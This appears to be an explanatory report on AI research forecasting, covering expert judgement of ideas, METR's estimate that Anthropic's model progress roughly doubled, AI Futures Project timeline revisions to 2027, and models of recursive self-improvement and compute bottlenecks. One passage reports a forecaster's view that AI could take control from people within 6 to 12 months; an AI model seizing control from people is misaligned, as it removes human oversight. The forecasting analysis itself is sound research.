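| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone ran an experiment, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the experts', rating them 6.00 against 4.83. After the experiments, the AI's ideas averaged 4.13 and the experts' 4.78, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI's proposals had apparently sounded better than they were. The average rating of the experts' ideas barely changed, but reviewers could still have misjudged which of them were best, because some ratings could have risen while others fell by as much.

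In both studies, judging an idea from its description was very unreliable. Both cover modest projects that a small team could finish in weeks or months. It is probably even harder to judge an idea such as continual learning, which might take years and a huge training run to prove.

### How much weight to give these judgements

Researchers can most reliably test ideas for making training more efficient. A gain deserves a good deal of trust if it appears at several model sizes, holds up against a well-tuned baseline, and has been replicated by another team. But most such gains are too small to move a forecast by more than a few months, and the past rate of algorithmic progress already includes similar gains.

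The ideas that could change a forecast by decades are much harder to test. Tworek and Sutton want a model that keeps learning from its work, but the loss at the end of training doesn't measure that ability. A model with an excellent scaling curve could still learn nothing after training, and a laboratory that compares designs only by their loss might discard the one that would learn best.

Expert opinion should therefore have only a small effect on a forecaster's estimate of whether an idea is missing. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that nothing is missing. The chance of a sceptical majority like the one in the AAAI survey might be, say, 80% if an idea were missing and 60% if nothing were, since many researchers wrongly doubted neural networks too. The survey should then lower the forecaster's 50% to about 43%. If the alternative is one missing idea, found at a rate of 0.1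 a year, the chance of having everything necessary within five years falls from 70% to 65%.

Forecasters should give opinion even less weight when the question is which idea will turn out to be the missing one. Experts did no better than chance when comparing pairs of published ideas, so a better-sounding argument is little reason to favour LeCun's approach over Sutton's or Chollet's. Results would be a much better reason. If one of their companies showed that its models learned more from each month of work than language models do, with an advantage that grew across three or four model sizes, and another laboratory could reproduce this, forecasters should move their dates by far more than any survey has justified.

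## Whether AI systems will find the missing ideas faster

Most of the estimates so far assume that people search for the missing ideas. If AI does the searching instead, it might find even a large number of them quickly. In the earlier illustration, finding three missing ideas took a median of 27 years, which would fall to less than three years if AI made the whole search ten times as fast. So even if LeCun and Sutton are right that language models lack something basic, transformative AI could still arrive soon, because language models could help find the approach that replaces them.

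AI systems will find the missing ideas faster only if they speed up the whole search. Producing ideas quickly saves little time if the experiments to test them still take years, and a system that only refines known methods might never find the missing ideas.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence about speed comes from one company, Anthropic. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, ending on October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

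The main public measurement is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

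METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So the speed-up seems to have come mostly from AI helping researchers who were still in charge of the work.

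Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which someone forecasting the search for new ideas would most want to see. METR took no payment from Anthropic and could have reached a less dramatic conclusion, but the 80% figure is still a judgement that others have to take largely on trust.

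Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as roughly twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

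To double the overall rate of progress, AI has to make researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) gives two reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Some of the growth in effective compute comes from larger training runs, so better methods have to provide all of the extra growth. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more of it.

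In Kwa's model, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year in early 2026, so doubling the rate of progress means 169-fold growth a year (13 × 13). If compute itself still grows 2.6-fold a year, software efficiency has to grow 65-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is 2.6 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers must then work 2.6², or about 6.7, times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for smaller speed-ups.

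| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.6 | 6.7 |

Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work more than twice as fast, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that they would now have to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speed-up in informal polls in October 2026, which seems to match that estimate.

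The polls are weak evidence, though, and METR treated them that way. Respondents can easily remember the report that took a day instead of a week and forget the meetings that took as long as ever. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter definition. A fourfold speed-up means that Anthropic would be just as happy if its staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. By that standard, a fourfold speed-up seemed very unlikely when Anthropic first reported it in the spring.

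Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. This assumes that working seven times as fast is worth as much as having 7², or 49, times as many people. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, the latest models make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, enough to speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

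However, the survey question compared the latest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out any speed-up that GPT-5.2 already provided. The true speed-up should therefore be higher than 1.3, as Tadepalli also expects, but it would have to be far higher to reach 7 or 12.

Other measurements don't settle the matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that eight times as much code still implies researchers are more than twice as fast. Randomised trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. A METR trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) tried again with newer tools, but in *We are Changing our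 Developer Productivity Experiment Design* they considered the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

Tadepalli's other explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the previous trend implied, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no help from AI, which would account for about a quarter of the measured acceleration. Tadepalli thinks the company almost certainly increased experiment compute, since productive researchers can make better use of chips. AI would then still be partly responsible for the speed-up, but the speed-up would be harder to sustain because it would depend on buying more and more hardware.

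Google DeepMind's recovery in late 2026 also suggests that better internal AI was not yet decisive. DeepMind's internal models seemed weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, yet its public models caught up with theirs. If better internal AI were decisive, the gap should have grown. The recovery doesn't rule out that internal AI has a large effect, because a company that is behind can also copy what its rivals have shown to work.

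A moderate estimate fits this evidence better than either extreme. Applying METR's 80% to the 1.4-fold figure for all developers gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3, which requires researchers to be a little over twice as fast. That is consistent with Kwa's argument about code and with the polls being badly inflated. However, the researchers who saw the redacted evidence believed the effect was larger, and they had better information than any of their critics.

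### Why one forecast moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project used METR's central estimates without adjusting them. Under those estimates, progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario that had until then been ahead of actual progress.

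Their simplest forecast extrapolates research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the effort. Their model measures an AI's taste on a scale of human researchers, somewhat like an IQ scale, and assumes that it rises with effective compute. Better taste means that each experiment teaches more. Suppose AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and needs that of the best in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations higher. If it gains 0.26 standard deviations a month, it gets there in a year. At half that pace, which would be the historical one if progress has doubled, it takes two. (The rate is invented, but it shows why a faster trend alone moves the date a long way.)

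The project compared this with several other methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| How far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

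The forecasters moved this milestone to 2027 and also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. This was a large revision, since in August Lifland and colleagues had given January 2030 as Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone that requires no research taste.

The agreement between methods is less reassuring because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If the company is unusual or its staff are too optimistic, several of the dates are wrong together. Only the last method includes further acceleration from automation. It simulates many futures and discards those that don't match METR's finding, but nearly all of them fail to match, even with the most aggressive settings. This may mean that the real world is a case that is unlikely under the model, or that the model is wrong. The forecasters looked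 for the cause but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

In the median surviving run, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The forecasters inferred this from the speed of progress, without any direct measurement, and more experiments, faster coding or better data could also explain that speed. Direct tests have been less encouraging. For example, the language model's research ideas lost their advantage once people carried them out. But those tests used older models, so they don't refute the inference.

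Other forecasters moved in the same direction. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Paul Christiano, who defended smooth progress against Yudkowsky in 2021, now thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli points out that even if one arrives then, it might not lead directly to AI that can do everyone else's work, because companies may first have to collect data about jobs outside AI research. METR's assessment does not cover that step.

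### When faster research speeds itself up

Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. Each improvement makes AI systems more productive at research, but it also leaves harder ideas to find. Whether this loop speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

Kwa's formula makes the condition exact. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and every doubling of software efficiency S doubles the amount of useful labour those chips provide. Research output is then proportional to S^α, and the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to

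S^(α−β).

The ratio α/β is the return to research effort, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when researchers double their total effort. Growth accelerates if this ratio is above one, since each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. If the ratio is below one, each doubling takes longer, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take for three values of β. It assumes that the first doubling takes six months, that α is 0.5, and that the growth rate is constant within each doubling.

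| β | Return to effort | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 13% shorter | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 15% longer | 121 months |

A modest difference in how fast ideas get harder to find can change the result from three years to ten. Nobody knows this rate for AI research well enough to say which row applies. With Lifland's settings, an earlier version of the AI Futures Model gave a 38% chance that improvements in research taste would be enough to keep the loop accelerating. The median run still went from automated coding to superintelligence in five years, because the loop can produce a lot of progress before it slows down.

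METR's researchers found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the following year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Their analysis of the bottlenecks is among the redacted material, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for this loop.)

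Recent acceleration isn't strong evidence that the return to research effort is above one. Progress can also speed up because AI takes over a growing share of the tasks, which Kwa's formula represents by dividing labour by 1 − f. If AI goes from doing half the tasks to doing three-quarters, effective labour doubles, whatever the return is. That source of growth ends when AI does all the tasks. Only then does the outcome depend on whether AI researchers improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. No company has reached that point yet.

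### The cost of testing ideas

The table of doublings assumes that more thinking can always make up for a fixed supply of chips. But researchers might think of every useful experiment and then have to wait for the results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table below assumes that researchers work 10 or 100 times as fast with no more computing power, and that the two inputs have equal weight. The elasticity is 2 in the first row, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The last column divides the earlier 27-year wait for three missing ideas by the gain in research output from a tenfold speed-up.

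| How well thinking replaces computing | Output at 10 times the speed | Output at 100 times the speed | Median wait at 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | 6 years |
| Moderately | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 8 years |
| Poorly | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 15 years |

In the last row, even infinitely fast researchers could only double their output. Cotra's calculation, which squares the speed-up in software progress, uses the middle row.

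Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing replaced each other easily, but in a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models, they hardly did so at all. The second model is closer to the truth if researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale, because each experiment then becomes more expensive as the leading AI models grow. The estimates can't show which model is right, because the data cover only four companies over ten years, and spending on staff and chips rose together during that time.

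Whether AI systems will find the missing ideas faster depends on whether those ideas are scale-dependent innovations, which show their value only in large runs. AI could run thousands of small, cheap experiments to find an idea that works at any scale. But if the next important idea resembles the transformer, a small test might show a modest gain or none, and somebody would still have to pay for a large test.

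More ideas don't help if a laboratory can't choose between them. In the earlier example of retesting, 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones out of 100 passed a small test, so a laboratory that can run ten large tests a year will find about three good ideas. If AI supplies 1,000 ideas, 80 good and 180 bad ones pass, and the laboratory still finds about three. But if better research taste reduces the share of bad ideas that pass from 20% to 2%, the laboratory can find eight good ideas among the original 100. Improving research taste would therefore help much more than generating more ideas, which is a good reason for the AI Futures Project to build its forecast around taste.

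AI researchers can at least test their ideas more easily than most scientists can, because their experiments run on computers and don't require growing cells or waiting for a patient to recover. But large training runs still take weeks or months, and the laboratory has to pay for each one.

### Whether AI can find an unfamiliar idea

AI could double the pace of ordinary improvements without helping to solve a problem like continual learning. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and people have to climb for the rest.

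An AI system that can find only the easy improvements will still give a laboratory a burst of progress. Suppose people would have found those improvements over the next three years and AI finds them in one. Progress on them is three times as fast for a year, and then further progress depends on people again. Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 could be partly a burst of this kind. It will last longer if each new model can solve harder problems than the one before, as has happened so far in programming.

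Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI's capabilities are growing. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But in July, Epoch AI judged in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had so far come from applying known techniques. Epoch AI had also collected 50 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and AI had solved only three of them.

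Epoch AI wrote this before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its judgement may already be out of date. If AI can settle questions that mathematicians worked on for decades, it might also find overlooked ideas in machine learning, where backpropagation went largely unnoticed for 16 years.

Searching for ideas is unusually easy in mathematics, though, because failed attempts take little time and a proof checker can reject a wrong answer without an experiment. Many ideas in machine learning need a training run before anyone can tell whether they work.

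The theorems themselves have probably not made AI cheaper to train. Most of a transformer's operations go into multiplying matrices, and a result about points in a plane doesn't speed that up.

AI has improved training more directly by rewriting code. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic can't expect the same speedup on its large training runs, because engineers have already optimised the code for them. A run that keeps its chips 40% busy can become at most 2.5 times as fast through better use of those chips. Improvements of this kind are also among the easiest to find, because a timer shows immediately whether the new code is faster.

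As of August 2026, there was little public evidence that AI had sped up the discovery of better algorithms, although METR found a sharp rise in newly discovered security flaws. This seems at odds with Anthropic's doubled pace. Companies have good reason to keep their best optimisations secret and may be doing so, or Anthropic's gains may have come more from data and extra experiments than from new algorithms.

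AI research also involves questions without a checkable answer. Researchers can measure whether a training run has become cheaper, and METR measured Anthropic's progress mostly on well-specified tasks. Deciding whether the field has been training the wrong kind of system is much more open-ended, and Greenblatt found that AI still had poor judgement about less clear-cut decisions in many fields. Most researchers who think an idea is missing believe the field has made this kind of mistake, so LeCun and Sutton could accept all of METR's numbers without changing their minds.

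Open-ended problems may be less of an obstacle than they seem, because people can sometimes turn them into problems with checkable answers. Chollet did this for the ability to learn new rules by creating the ARC puzzles, and within seven years AI had nearly mastered the first two versions. Somebody could do the same for continual learning by putting AI agents into hundreds of simulated jobs and scoring how much they improve. AI could then use that score to test thousands of learning methods. The search would be fast only if the simulated jobs were short and still predicted how well an agent would do in a real one. Checking that prediction would mean leaving some agents in real jobs for months.
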